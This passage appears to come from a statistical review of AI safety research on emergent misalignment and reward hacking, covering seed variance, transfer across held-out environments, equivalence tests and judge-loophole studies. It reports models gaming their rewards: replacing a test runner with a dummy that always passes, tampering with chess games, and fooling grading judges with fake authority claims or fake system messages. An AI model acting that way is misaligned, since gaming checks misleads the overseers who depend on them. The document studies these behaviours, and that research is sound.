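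The million responses make the measurement of each trained model fairly precise, but the sample size for estimating the share of open models that consistently show the effect is only 12. Two of the 12 do, or 17%, with an exact 95% interval from 2% to 48%. One of the 12 has a result for only one seed, and dropping it gives two out of 11 and an interval from 2% to 52%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent draws. Models within each of the four families share much of their training, and at least three are base versions of others in the set.

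Some of their results show how much the seed can matter. Positive numbers mean that insecure code made the model less aligned than secure code did.

| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
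| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | None |

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model that Jose and Stastny used, had a nearly significant rise with one seed and a significant fall with the other. Either run alone could have supported a confident and wrong conclusion. The p-values are also somewhat too small if the three completions of each sentence resemble each other, since the test treats all 720 completions as independent.

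Requiring significance with both seeds guards against false alarms, but it also misses more real effects. If a single run has an 80% chance of detecting an effect, two runs both detect it only 64% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B counts as inconsistent because one of its p-values was 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. Its two estimates are about one point apart, and the standard error of the first is about half a point, so sampling noise may explain much of the difference.

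A better use of the second seed is to estimate the spread between runs. Eleven models have two runs each, and pooling their gaps gives a standard deviation of 0.53 points with 11 degrees of freedom. The multiplier is then 2.2 instead of 12.7, and the interval for a model's two-run average is about ±0.8 points. By that standard, insecure code clearly lowered alignment in four models: the first three in the table and the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1. It also seems to have raised alignment in GPT-OSS-20B. The calculation assumes that all the models vary equally between runs. The p-values are evidence against this, since neither of GPT-OSS-20B's changes was significant on its own. Even so, two seeds per model can be enough to estimate the variation between seeds if a study covers enough models.

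Schreiber and Goldstein also report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the strength of the effect across the 12 models and GPT-4o. With 13 models, the 95% interval for that correlation is about 0.2 to 0.9. They acknowledge that the two most strongly affected models, or differences between model families, may account for it. If the correlation is real, it would help explain the UK results, because consistent effects appeared only above 200 billion parameters and the largest model in the UK reproduction has 120 billion. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a related null result.

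Their checkpoint results support the earlier concern about hand-picked checkpoints. In the two Qwen3-235B runs, each about 40 steps long, the last checkpoint before a significant effect was at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other. A comparison at step 20 would show one affected model and one apparently unaffected model, though both ended up with similar scores.

### How much results usually vary between seeds

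A researcher who can do only one or two runs can't take a typical between-run spread from other work, because measurements of it from 2025 and 2026 differ too much.

At the low end of variation between seeds, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on coding problems with three seeds. The share of problems solved had a standard deviation across seeds below 0.5 percentage points for a 32-billion-parameter model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. The training methods differed by much more than that and ranked in the same order for every seed, so two or three runs are plenty in such a case.

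In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences in accuracy between training recipes. They then trained one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect they had measured, and the standard deviation was 4.4 points, compared with a sampling margin of ±3.4. They suggest that about one run in three collapses, but the exact confidence interval for one failure in three runs is 1% to 91%.

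They also give a formula for the number of runs per condition needed to detect a difference Δ when runs have a standard deviation σ:

n ≈ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²

The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 90% power. With σ = 4.4, detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. With the 18.4-point spread of Olmo 7B on Frame Colleague, detecting a 20-point difference would take about 18 runs per condition.

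Safety measurements fall between these extremes. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. In every combination, though, fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially above the original model's. A single run would have shown the direction of the effect but would have been a poor basis for comparing two datasets whose effects differed by a few points.

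The spread between seeds has to be measured for each outcome, because the skill that training rewards is not always the most stable one. The BERT copies had steady accuracy but very different levels of bias. Olmo 7B learned to hack with both seeds but framed its colleague at very different rates. One explanation for these two results is that training corrects any run that falls behind on the rewarded skill, while nothing corrects behaviour that the reward does not measure. In the Greek study, however, accuracy varied between the three runs, although all of them reasoned in Greek equally reliably.

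Varying the seed also measures only the variation from the part of training that researchers repeat. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. The standard deviations were 3.5 points between data recipes, 2.7 between base models trained on the same recipe, 2.1 between seeds for the later training and 0.15 from sampling. Four later-training seeds on one base model gave a standard error of 2.93 points for the recipe's average. Two base models with one seed each gave a lower standard error, 2.43 points, with half as many final models. Reaching a standard error of 1 point would take 12 base models with one seed each. With fewer than eight base models, no number of later-training seeds would be enough.

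## Uneven transfer and null results: the Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS study

A trained model can hack constantly in one held-out environment and almost never in another. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, June 2026) describes this pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Both models showed almost none of the wider misalignment that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had found after similar training.

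The researchers trained both models by reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding environments. They used both new and existing environments, and edited a few of the existing ones to make them easier to exploit. Unlike the UK researchers, they never told the models about the hacks in prompts or synthetic documents, so the models had to find them by trial and error. They also designed one set of tasks so that no single hack would work on all of them. GPT-OSS-120B got around this by replacing the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

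They then tested the models in environments that they had kept out of training:

| Held-out environment | Opportunity to hack | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | Short tasks with gameable grading, many unrelated to software | More hacking, including on tasks unrelated to software |
| ImpossibleBench | Coding problems with wrong tests, which only a hack can pass | More hacking |
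| Chess | Tampering with the game instead of beating a strong chess program | More hacking |
| Extra processors | Using more processors than allowed to speed up a calculation | Steadily more hacking as training went on, mainly by a route the researchers had not expected |
| Log hacks | A flaw similar to some in training | Little success, though the researchers had expected close to 100% |
| Maze | A scoring file that the model could find and read | Hacked in the few attempts where the model found the file |
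| Number guessing | A high-scoring action that the model had to discover | Took the action once discovered, but rarely explored enough to discover it |

Yudelson and Ivanov plot the hack rates but do not give the numerical values, and they do not report the number of attempts or training runs. Their wording suggests one main run per model. The statistical examples below therefore use invented numbers.

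### Why an average misdescribes uneven transfer

Suppose the transfer gains in eight held-out environments are 60, 45, 30, 5, 2, 0, 0 and −2 percentage points. The average is 17.5 points, but the closest individual gains, 5 and 30, are each 12.5 points away from it. The three largest gains average 45 points, and the other five average 1 point.

Like o3's pooled hack rate, the average depends mostly on the mix of environments. It would be about 34 points with six environments of the first kind and two of the second, but 12 points with two of the first kind and six of the second.

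A significance test on the average gain is also misleading here, because it can miss transfer that is clear in individual environments. Each model made 100 attempts in each environment, so any one gain has a standard error of at most about 7 points, and gains of 30, 45 and 60 points are far too large to be noise. But the eight gains have a standard deviation of 24.2 points, which gives their average a standard error of 8.6 points and a p-value of about 0.08.

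Transfer can be this uneven even if training changes the model's willingness to hack by the same amount everywhere. To hack, a model must notice a flaw and then choose to use it. Suppose the model uses a flaw it has noticed 10% of the time before training and 80% of the time after. Its hack rate then rises by 70 percentage points in an environment where it always notices the flaw, but by only about 2 points in one where it notices the flaw in 3% of attempts.

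The maze and number-guessing results fit this explanation, because the models usually exploited the flaw when they came across it. Yudelson and Ivanov also observed that the models tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop. Researchers could test the explanation by running each held-out environment twice, once unchanged and once with the flaw described in the prompt. If the gains were similar across environments when the prompt described the flaw, the unevenness would come from the search for flaws.

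### A prediction interval for the next environment

A developer about to use a trained model in a new setting needs a prediction interval for the gain there, like the one for the GPT-3.5 datasets, rather than a confidence interval for the average gain.

The calculation starts from two sources of error. Suppose the gains in environments of this kind have a true average μ and a standard deviation σ. The gain in a new environment differs from μ with variance σ². The average of G observed gains also differs from μ, with variance σ²/G. If the new environment is independent of the old ones, the variances add, so the variance of the difference between the new gain and the observed average is

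σ² + σ²/G = σ²(1 + 1/G)

Replacing σ with the observed standard deviation s and using the t multiplier for G − 1 degrees of freedom gives the 95% prediction interval:

observed average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/G)

The confidence interval for the average has only the second source of error, so it is the observed average ± t × s × √(1/G). The t multiplier for eight environments is 2.36. The two intervals are

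- confidence interval for the average: 17.5 ± 20.3, or about −3 to 38 points
- prediction interval for one new environment: 17.5 ± 60.8, or about −43 to 78 points.

With G environments, the prediction interval is √(G + 1) times as wide as the confidence interval, or three times as wide for eight environments. Adding environments would shrink the confidence interval toward zero width, but the prediction interval would still extend at least about 1.96σ on each side, because new environments would still differ from one another.

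This prediction interval is for a gain measured in the same way, with the same chance error from a limited number of attempts. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) gives a version for the true effect in a new setting, which replaces σ² with τ², the variance that remains after removing chance error within each study. At 100 attempts per model and environment, this would move each end of the example interval by at most about 2 points.

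Medical researchers face the same problem when they combine trials from different hospitals. In one of IntHout and colleagues' examples, seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps gave an average effect of −0.51 standard deviations on symptom scores, with a confidence interval of −0.96 to −0.07 and a prediction interval of −1.60 to 0.58. The treatment helped on average, but there was an estimated 15% chance that it would do nothing or cause harm in a new setting.

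Among 479 meta-analyses with a statistically significant average effect and some variation between trials, 72% had a prediction interval that included the possibility of no effect. In 20%, the interval even included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction.

### Where the bell curve fails

The prediction interval of −43 to 78 points doesn't account for the comparison model's hack rate, which limits how far the rate can fall. A fall of 43 points is possible only if that model hacks in at least 43% of attempts. If it hacks in 5% of attempts, the largest possible fall is 5 points.

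The formula allows such falls because it assumes gains follow a bell curve. A bell curve with the example's average and standard deviation would put about 21% of environments below −2 points, where none of the eight are, and only 9% between −2 and 5 points, where five of them are. The data have a cluster near zero and a few large gains, so the symmetrical curve has to extend far below zero to reach 60 points above it. IntHout and colleagues warn that prediction intervals depend on the bell-curve assumption and are imprecise with few studies.

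A simpler interval uses only the order of the gains. If a ninth environment comes from the same population as the first eight, its gain is equally likely to have any rank from first to ninth, so it has at most a 2/9 chance of falling outside the range of the first eight. The observed range, −2 to 60 points, is therefore a 78% prediction interval. A 95% interval would require 39 environments with the same method.

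It may be more useful to predict whether a new environment will have a large gain. Three of the eight environments had gains of at least 30 points, but with so few environments, the exact 95% interval for the share with gains that large is wide, from 9% to 76%.

With so few environments, the best summary is to list every environment with its hack rates before and after training and the number of attempts. A forest plot shows this information in one row per environment, with a dot for the gain and a line for its interval. Guddat, Grouven and colleagues (2012), in *A note on the graphical presentation of prediction intervals in random-effects meta-analyses*, note that these plots usually look the same whether or not the analysis assumes a single true effect. Adding a separate bar for the prediction interval would show the difference, but for data as lopsided as the example's, the individual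 rows are more informative than either interval.

### An explanation found after the results

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest two moderators (features that make an effect larger or smaller) for their results. Gains were large in environments similar to the training environments, which were almost all software tasks, and in environments where it was fairly obvious how the model earned its score.

Both suggestions are plausible, but the researchers made them after seeing which gains were large. Suppose exactly three of the eight environments in the example are software tasks, and those three have the largest gains. There are 56 ways to choose three environments out of eight, so a label fixed in advance would match the top three by chance only 1.8% of the time. If the researchers could have considered ten unrelated features that each apply to three environments, the chance that at least one would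 match is 16%.

Flexible definitions raise the risk further. In the chess environment, the task is a board game but the hack involves tampering with software, so a researcher who already knew the result could count the environment as either a game or a software task. An explanation that allows either closeness to training or obvious scoring also fits more patterns than one that uses only one of those features.

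Two results from the study go against a purely software-based explanation. Hacking also rose on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks, and Kimi K2.5 never discovered the hacks in SWE-Fixer, a software environment it was trained on.

A proper test would need new environments. The researchers would write down what counts as close to software, and people who had not seen the results would classify each environment. Because software tasks may also have more obvious scoring, both the software group and the non-software group should include tasks with obvious scoring and tasks with hidden scoring. If gains within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 20-point difference between the groups with 90% power would take about 12 environments per group.

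Even then, software environments might have larger gains just because they are easier to hack. The researchers could check this by training a second set of models on exploitable tasks outside software. If closeness to training explains the difference, these models should have larger gains outside software.

### What six evaluations near zero rule out

Yudelson and Ivanov ran Anthropic's six misalignment evaluations on both models before and after training. Scores were close to zero throughout, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, both before and after training. Rates of harmful answers to Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions were around 1%. An automated audit of GPT-OSS-120B with Petri found no significant change.

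The researchers also tried to produce misalignment. Partway through training, they began telling the model in strong terms never to hack, hoping it would learn to defy instructions it associated with being good. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, but after about 50 steps the misalignment scores had hardly changed. This makes the null result somewhat more convincing, because the researchers were looking for the effect and had reason to report it.

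How much the result rules out depends on the claim. The table gives exact one-sided 95% upper limits for a count of zero, assuming 100 attempts in an evaluation and one independent training run for each of the two models.

| What produced no effect | Number | Could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in one evaluation | 100 | 3% of attempts misaligned |
| Evaluations | 6 | 39% of such evaluations show an effect |
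| Training runs | 2 | 78% of such runs produce misalignment |

More attempts would lower only the first limit. The second limit is valid only if the six evaluations are a random sample of possible evaluations and each could have detected an effect. One of the six, Exfil Offer, uses a cipher that most open models could not decode. If Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B could not decode it either, only five evaluations are informative and the second limit rises to 45%.

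The evaluations also differ from training in format and subject. A commenter on the study asked whether misalignment might appear in contexts that resemble the training tasks, for example with the same prompts. If none of the evaluations use such prompts, they could miss this misalignment no matter how many there are.

### Equivalence testing

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

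An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual procedure, called two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the results, the researchers choose the smallest change that would matter, such as 2 percentage points in either direction.
2. They test the hypothesis that the true change is a rise of 2 points or more.
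3. They test the hypothesis that it is a fall of 2 points or more.
4. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that any change is too small to matter.

This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and 2 points. The interval is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests has a 5% error rate.

Suppose a model gives one misaligned answer in 100 attempts before training and one in 100 afterwards. The estimated change is zero, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The 90% interval is about ±2.3 points, which is too wide to rule out a change of 2 points. If the counts were ten in 1,000 both times, the interval would be about ±0.7 points, and the researchers could rule out a change of that size. An ordinary significance test would give a p-value of 1 in both cases.

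The outcome depends on the bounds, so researchers need to justify them. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what size of effect would change a decision. They note that regulators treat two versions of a drug as equivalent if the 90% interval for the ratio of their average levels in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. No such convention exists for misalignment. A bound of 10 points on the composite score would be too wide to be useful for comparison with the UK study, where document-trained Olmo 32B had composite scores of only about 6%.

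Lakens describes a rule that judges a replication by whether it can rule out the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. A replication of an experiment on organic food and moral judgement used this rule and ruled out effects of that size. The rule works poorly when the original study has only two seeds, because such a study can detect only very large effects, and ruling those out is little evidence against a moderate effect.

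A claim about the training method, as opposed to one trained model, also needs enough runs. Lakens gives a formula for the number needed in each condition, which for 80% power and a true effect of zero is approximately

n ≈ 2 × [(1.645 + 1.282) × σ/Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the bound. If σ were 18.4 points, as it was for document-trained Olmo 7B on Frame Colleague, ruling out a 10-point change in either direction would take about 58 runs per condition. Testing only for a rise, the direction that matters for safety, would take about 42. Far fewer would be enough if runs were more consistent, but we can't establish that from one run per model.

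An equivalence test on an average can also hide a large effect on one evaluation, so the bounds should apply to each evaluation separately. In the UK study, most of the misalignment came from one evaluation. A study without that evaluation might pass an equivalence test on the average of the others and still miss the main effect.

### Whether the two studies disagree

The UK study by Golechha and colleagues found some misalignment after reward hacking, while Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially none. The results do not conflict for GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that both studies trained. In the UK study, its misalignment increased minimally when the prompt described the hacks, and decreased significantly when the researchers combined documents with such a prompt. With documents alone, the model never learned to hack, so that setting could not test whether hacking causes misalignment. The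 UK study's clearest increases in misalignment were in the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not use.

Comparing which results were significant can easily exaggerate a disagreement. Gelman and Stern warned against this in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). A later blog post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), gives an example in which two identical experiments produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence, but the estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors above zero, only 1.5 apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times that of either estimate, so the difference is about 1.1 of its own standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.28.

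The right method is to estimate the difference between the studies' rates and its standard error. On Frame Colleague, the two document-trained runs of Olmo 32B had rates of 25% and 15%, which give a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B scored zero in a single run and that its rate would vary between runs as much as Olmo's did. The standard error of the difference is then √(7.1²/2 + 7.1²), or 8.7 points, so the difference is 2.3 standard errors. With only one degree of freedom, the p-value is 0.26. Three runs are too few to show that the two kinds of training lead to different rates, even though these particular trained models almost certainly differ.

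If more runs did establish a difference, its cause would still be unclear, because the studies differ in many ways at once. Yudelson and Ivanov discuss five explanations and give reasons to doubt each one:

| Possible reason for less misalignment | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B are resistant to it | Both became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples instead |
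| Varied hacks teach separate tricks, without a general character | The researchers proposed this after the fact, and too little training would look much the same |
| Nearly all the training tasks were software tasks | Other studies found misalignment after training only on software |
| Some detail of the reinforcement learning prevented it | GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack reliably |
| The models never read documents about the hacks | Anthropic and the UK institute also found misalignment without documents, when the prompt described the hacks |

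The second explanation is the opposite of a prediction that Golechha and colleagues published in March 2026. They expected more varied hacks, which are harder to memorise, to produce more misalignment. The later study used more varied hacks and found less misalignment, which counts somewhat against the prediction, though the models and training also differed.

Changing one factor within a single study is a better way to choose between explanations. Jose and Stastny trained the same model with and without synthetic documents and used the same evaluations for both. Misalignment rose in models that learned to hack, even without the documents, but not in runs that never learned to hack. This is good evidence that the documents are unnecessary for the effect, at least in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. But their prompts described the hacks, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model discovers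 hacks on its own.

Researchers could test the effect of describing the hacks by training the same model in the same environments with and without the description. If both conditions had the same number of runs, an exact two-sided test would need at least four runs per condition to reach significance at the 5% level.

### Weak training and unpublished failures

Yudelson and Ivanov say their training may have been too short and may have covered too few seeds and settings. Kimi K2.5 was harder to train than GPT-OSS-120B, partly because it hacked less often at the start. Near the end of its run, GPT-OSS-120B began to produce random text in a small fraction of attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run but say the underlying problem may have affected earlier checkpoints. They think the study provides almost no evidence against reward hacking leading to misalignment in future models.

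A commenter on their post claims that researchers privately made several attempts to produce misalignment by teaching models to hack through reinforcement learning, and did not publish them because they failed. Some of these attempts reportedly came before Anthropic published its positive result. If this is true, the published studies overstate how often the effect occurs. For example, three of four studies (those by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, and Jose and Stastny) found at least some misalignment, which is 75%, with an exact 95% interval of 19% to 99%. Adding six unpublished failures would reduce the share to 30%, with an interval of 7% to 65%.

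The figure of six is invented, because the commenter gives no number. The commenter also omits the models, the number of runs and the evaluations and, most importantly, does not say whether the models learned to hack. If they did not, the experiments would reveal nothing about the consequences of hacking. Several people may also have heard about the same few failures, which would make the failures seem more numerous.

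Some failures have been published, including EleutherAI's unsuccessful attempt to produce hacking by reinforcement learning and Yudelson and Ivanov's null result. The comment is a reason to doubt any estimate of how common the effect is, but it gives no basis for correcting one. It is much weaker evidence that the effect doesn't exist, since unpublished failures elsewhere cannot explain why Jose and Stastny's hacking models became misaligned while their non-hacking ones did not.

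## Drawing conclusions from few training runs: the judge-loophole study

Detecting a small change in an average takes many training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99 runs per condition.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which family of loopholes a model would exploit first, a question that fewer runs can answer. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems. Its only reward was the verdict of a second language model, the judge, which compared each answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept text that isn't an answer, such as a lone punctuation mark, gibberish or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers studied 14 families of these loopholes, 13 of them from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From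 Accuracy to Robustness*.

The researchers tested each model against the same judge that had supplied its rewards, so this is not a transfer experiment. But the study has the same shortage of independent runs, which the researchers handle more carefully than most.

### Predicting the first loophole

Training can reinforce a loophole only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. Before training, the researchers measured the model's propensity (how often it produced each family) and the judge's acceptance rate for a typical example of that family. The model gives 256 responses in each training step, so the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

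exposure = 256 × propensity × acceptance rate

The table shows two runs in which the researchers had raised the propensities of just two families.

| Run | Family | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | Unsupported explanations | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | Unsupported explanations | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
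| 2 | Fake system messages | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The acceptance rate alone points to the wrong family in run 1, and propensity alone does so in run 2.

Every ten steps, the researchers collected 200 answers and counted the wrong ones from each family that the judge accepted. They considered a family exploited once its share had risen by at least 5 points at two evaluations in a row. At least one family met this criterion in 12 of the 36 main runs. The family exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest acceptance rate in six and the highest propensity in two.

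The prediction covers only the first loophole. In three of the four runs where the other family had the higher acceptance rate, that family had replaced the first by the end of training. Recording the final loophole instead of the first would have made exposure look like a much worse predictor.

### Rotating the doses

Without help, the model almost never produced these texts. Only 19 of 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 families. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with examples of the loopholes. They split the families at random into three groups and rotated three doses over the groups:

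| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 families) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Group B (5 families) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Group C (4 families) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Each figure is the share of the fine-tuning examples that came from each family in the group. Every dose appears once in each row and column, an arrangement called a Latin square. If one family had the highest dose with every seed, its success might be due to the dose or to the judges accepting that family more often. Rotating the doses gives every family each dose once, so differences between families cannot be mistaken for an effect of dose.

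Khalifa and colleagues used a simpler design to compare doses, with separate fine-tuning sets in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples were hacks. Hacking rose most slowly with the 5% set in all three models they tested, which would happen about one time in 27 if the dose made no difference. A Latin square provides more comparisons for the same number of runs because every run includes all three doses.

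The drawback is that the families compete within a run. Once the model settles on one loophole, it produces little else, so a family with a high dose can keep the model from settling on another. At each dose, the four judges in the core runs gave the model 112 chances to exploit a family. It did so in none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. These counts may overstate how much the dose would matter for one family on its own.

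The 36 main runs consisted of three sets:

| Set | Judges | Problems | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 4 | Hard and easy | 24 | 7 |
| Held-out judges | 3 | Hard | 9 | 5 |
| Control, with no added loopholes | 1 | Hard | 3 | 0 |

The 33 runs with added loopholes started from only three checkpoints, one for each seed.

### Seven pairs in the same direction

The core runs form 12 pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same judge, starting checkpoint and seed, but one used hard problems and the other easy ones. In seven pairs, the model exploited a loophole only on the hard problems. In the other five, it did not exploit a loophole in either run.

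McNemar's test compares yes-or-no outcomes in pairs like these. It excludes the five pairs in which both runs had the same outcome, because they favour neither side. If difficulty made no difference, each of the other seven would be equally likely to favour either side. The probability that all seven favour hard problems would then be (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. Doubling it to allow for seven results in the opposite direction gives a p-value of 0.016. Holm's correction for the study's five main tests raises this to 0.031.

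When the pairs change in different directions, the p-value is found by adding up the tail of the coin-toss distribution. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 21 children tested for a breathing problem before and after a stem cell transplant. Seven had the problem only afterwards and one had it only before. The probability of one or fewer heads in eight tosses is 9/256, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.070.

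The training algorithm provides a separate reason to expect an effect of difficulty. The model attempts each problem eight times, and the algorithm compares each reward with the average for those eight attempts, then divides by their standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight, each accepted response has a weight of

√[7(1 − q)/(8q)]

A response has a weight of 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, and 0.35 if it is one of seven. The model rarely earns a reward honestly on hard problems, so an accepted hack there tends to be one of few accepted responses. The researchers estimate that it carried about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy problems.

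The p-value of 0.016 treats the seven pairs as independent, but they involve only three judges and three starting checkpoints. If each judge or each checkpoint counts as one observation instead, the result is 3 to 0 and the p-value is 0.25. The study also used only one set of hard problems and one set of easy ones, and the two sets differed in source as well as difficulty. More runs on the same two sets could not show which of these differences explains the result. That would require several pairs of hard and easy sets, with both sets in each pair drawn from the same source.

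By the same test, three seeds can establish little about how two judges differ. Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a judge to check answers made it more accurate but easier to hack during training. Lyu and colleagues tested one of those fine-tuned judges and its base model on hard problems. The model exploited the fine-tuned judge with all three seeds and the base judge with one. The outcomes differ for only two of the three seeds, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.5. The measured exposures are better evidence than this count. No family in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92, and the base judge's highest exposure reached 1.92 only with the seed where the model exploited that judge.

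### 252,252 groupings but 81 arrangements

To test whether a higher dose made exploitation more likely, the researchers scored each exploited family in the core runs 1, 2 or 3 by dose. There were nine cases of exploitation, including a second case in two of the runs. Seven involved the highest dose (3) and two the middle dose (2), for a total score of 25.

If the dose had no effect, the model would have exploited the same families in the same runs however the researchers had grouped them. The 14 families could have formed groups of five, five and four in

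14!/(5! × 5! × 4!) = 252,252

ways. The researchers recalculated the total for every grouping. The average was 18.1, and a total at least as far from the average as 25 occurred in 5.6% of the groupings, so the two-sided p-value is 0.056.

Even the strongest possible result would have given a p-value of 0.017. All nine cases of exploitation involved four families, and moving the other ten between groups leaves the total unchanged. The four families can be arranged among three groups in 3⁴ = 81 ways, each accounting on average for about 3,100 of the groupings, or 1.2%. The number of groupings therefore makes the test seem more precise than it is, as the number of attempts does when a study has few environments.

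The rotation also lowered the largest possible total from 27 to 26. Each family had the highest dose with only one seed, so if the model exploited a family with two seeds, at least one of those cases had to involve a lower dose. Drawing new groups for each seed would have allowed a smaller p-value, but some families might have had the same dose with every seed.

This test is exact because the researchers assigned the families at random. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns that many people wrongly believe such tests are exact even without random assignment. The p-value also depends on the method of random assignment. *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* gives an example with eight patients, four on each treatment. Three patients on the new treatment recover and none on the old one do. If any four of the eight could have received the new treatment,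 five of the 70 possible assignments would put all three recoveries in that group, so the one-sided p-value is 0.071. If the trial instead gave the new treatment to one patient from each successive pair, only 16 assignments were possible and two of them give this result, so the p-value is 0.125.

### Eighteen runs or nine checkpoints

The researchers later added six runs, including the two in the first table. Each started from a new checkpoint with only two added families, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. The model exploited a loophole in all six, bringing the number of runs with exploitation to 18.

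Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole in all 18 runs, while propensity alone did so in six. McNemar's test can compare the two scores by pairing their predictions for each run. The predictions differ in 12 runs, and exposure is correct in all 12, so the two-sided p-value is 2/2¹², or about 0.0005.

But the 18 runs started from only nine checkpoints. Propensity is a property of the starting model, so it ranks the families in the same order whichever judge the model trains against. If the top-ranked family is one that the judges tend to reject, that one mistake can count as several failed predictions. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison by checkpoint, counting a score as correct only if it predicted the first loophole in every run with exploitation from that checkpoint. The last row of the table is a separate calculation.

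| What counts as one observation | Exposure against propensity alone | Exposure against acceptance rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Run (18) | 12 to 0, p = 0.0005 | 10 to 0, p = 0.002 |
| Starting checkpoint (9) | 5 to 0, p = 0.063 | 7 to 0, p = 0.016 |
| Judge (7) | not calculated | at best 5 to 0, p = 0.063 |

The checkpoint is the better unit for the comparison with propensity. *Cluster-Robust Inference* advises researchers never to define clusters more finely than the level at which they assign a treatment. Here the treatment is the set of doses, which is the same for every run from a checkpoint. The p-value of 0.0005 would be too small for a claim about new starting models.

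The acceptance rate has the opposite problem because it depends only on the judge, so it ranks the families in the same order for every starting model. Of the seven judges, one accepted almost nothing, and the model never exploited it. Another accepted essentially one loophole, so the same family ranked first on both exposure and acceptance rate. At most five judges could therefore show that exposure predicts better, and even five out of five would not be significant at the 5% level. The data provide good evidence that exposure predicts better than acceptance rate for these judges, but weaker evidence for judges in general.

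A p-value of 0.063 is also close enough to 0.05 that the choice of test matters. Fagerland and colleagues found that the exact version of McNemar's test is too cautious, with false-alarm rates below 4% in all their scenarios when the target was 5%. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the two-sided p-value. For 5 to 0 this gives 0.0625 − 0.03125, or 0.031. However, their scenarios had at least ten pairs, slightly more than the nine checkpoints here. A researcher who switched tests after seeing 0.063 would also be choosing the more convenient answer. The count of 5 to 0 is more informative than whether the p-value falls just above or below 0.05.

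New checkpoints also took little computing time. The main experiment took about 175 GPU hours and used three starting checkpoints with added loopholes, while the six later runs took about 14 GPU hours and used six such checkpoints. A short fine-tuning run creates a new observation for the comparison with propensity, whereas reinforcement learning against more judges from an old checkpoint adds little to it.

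### Why the bootstrap gives a smaller p-value

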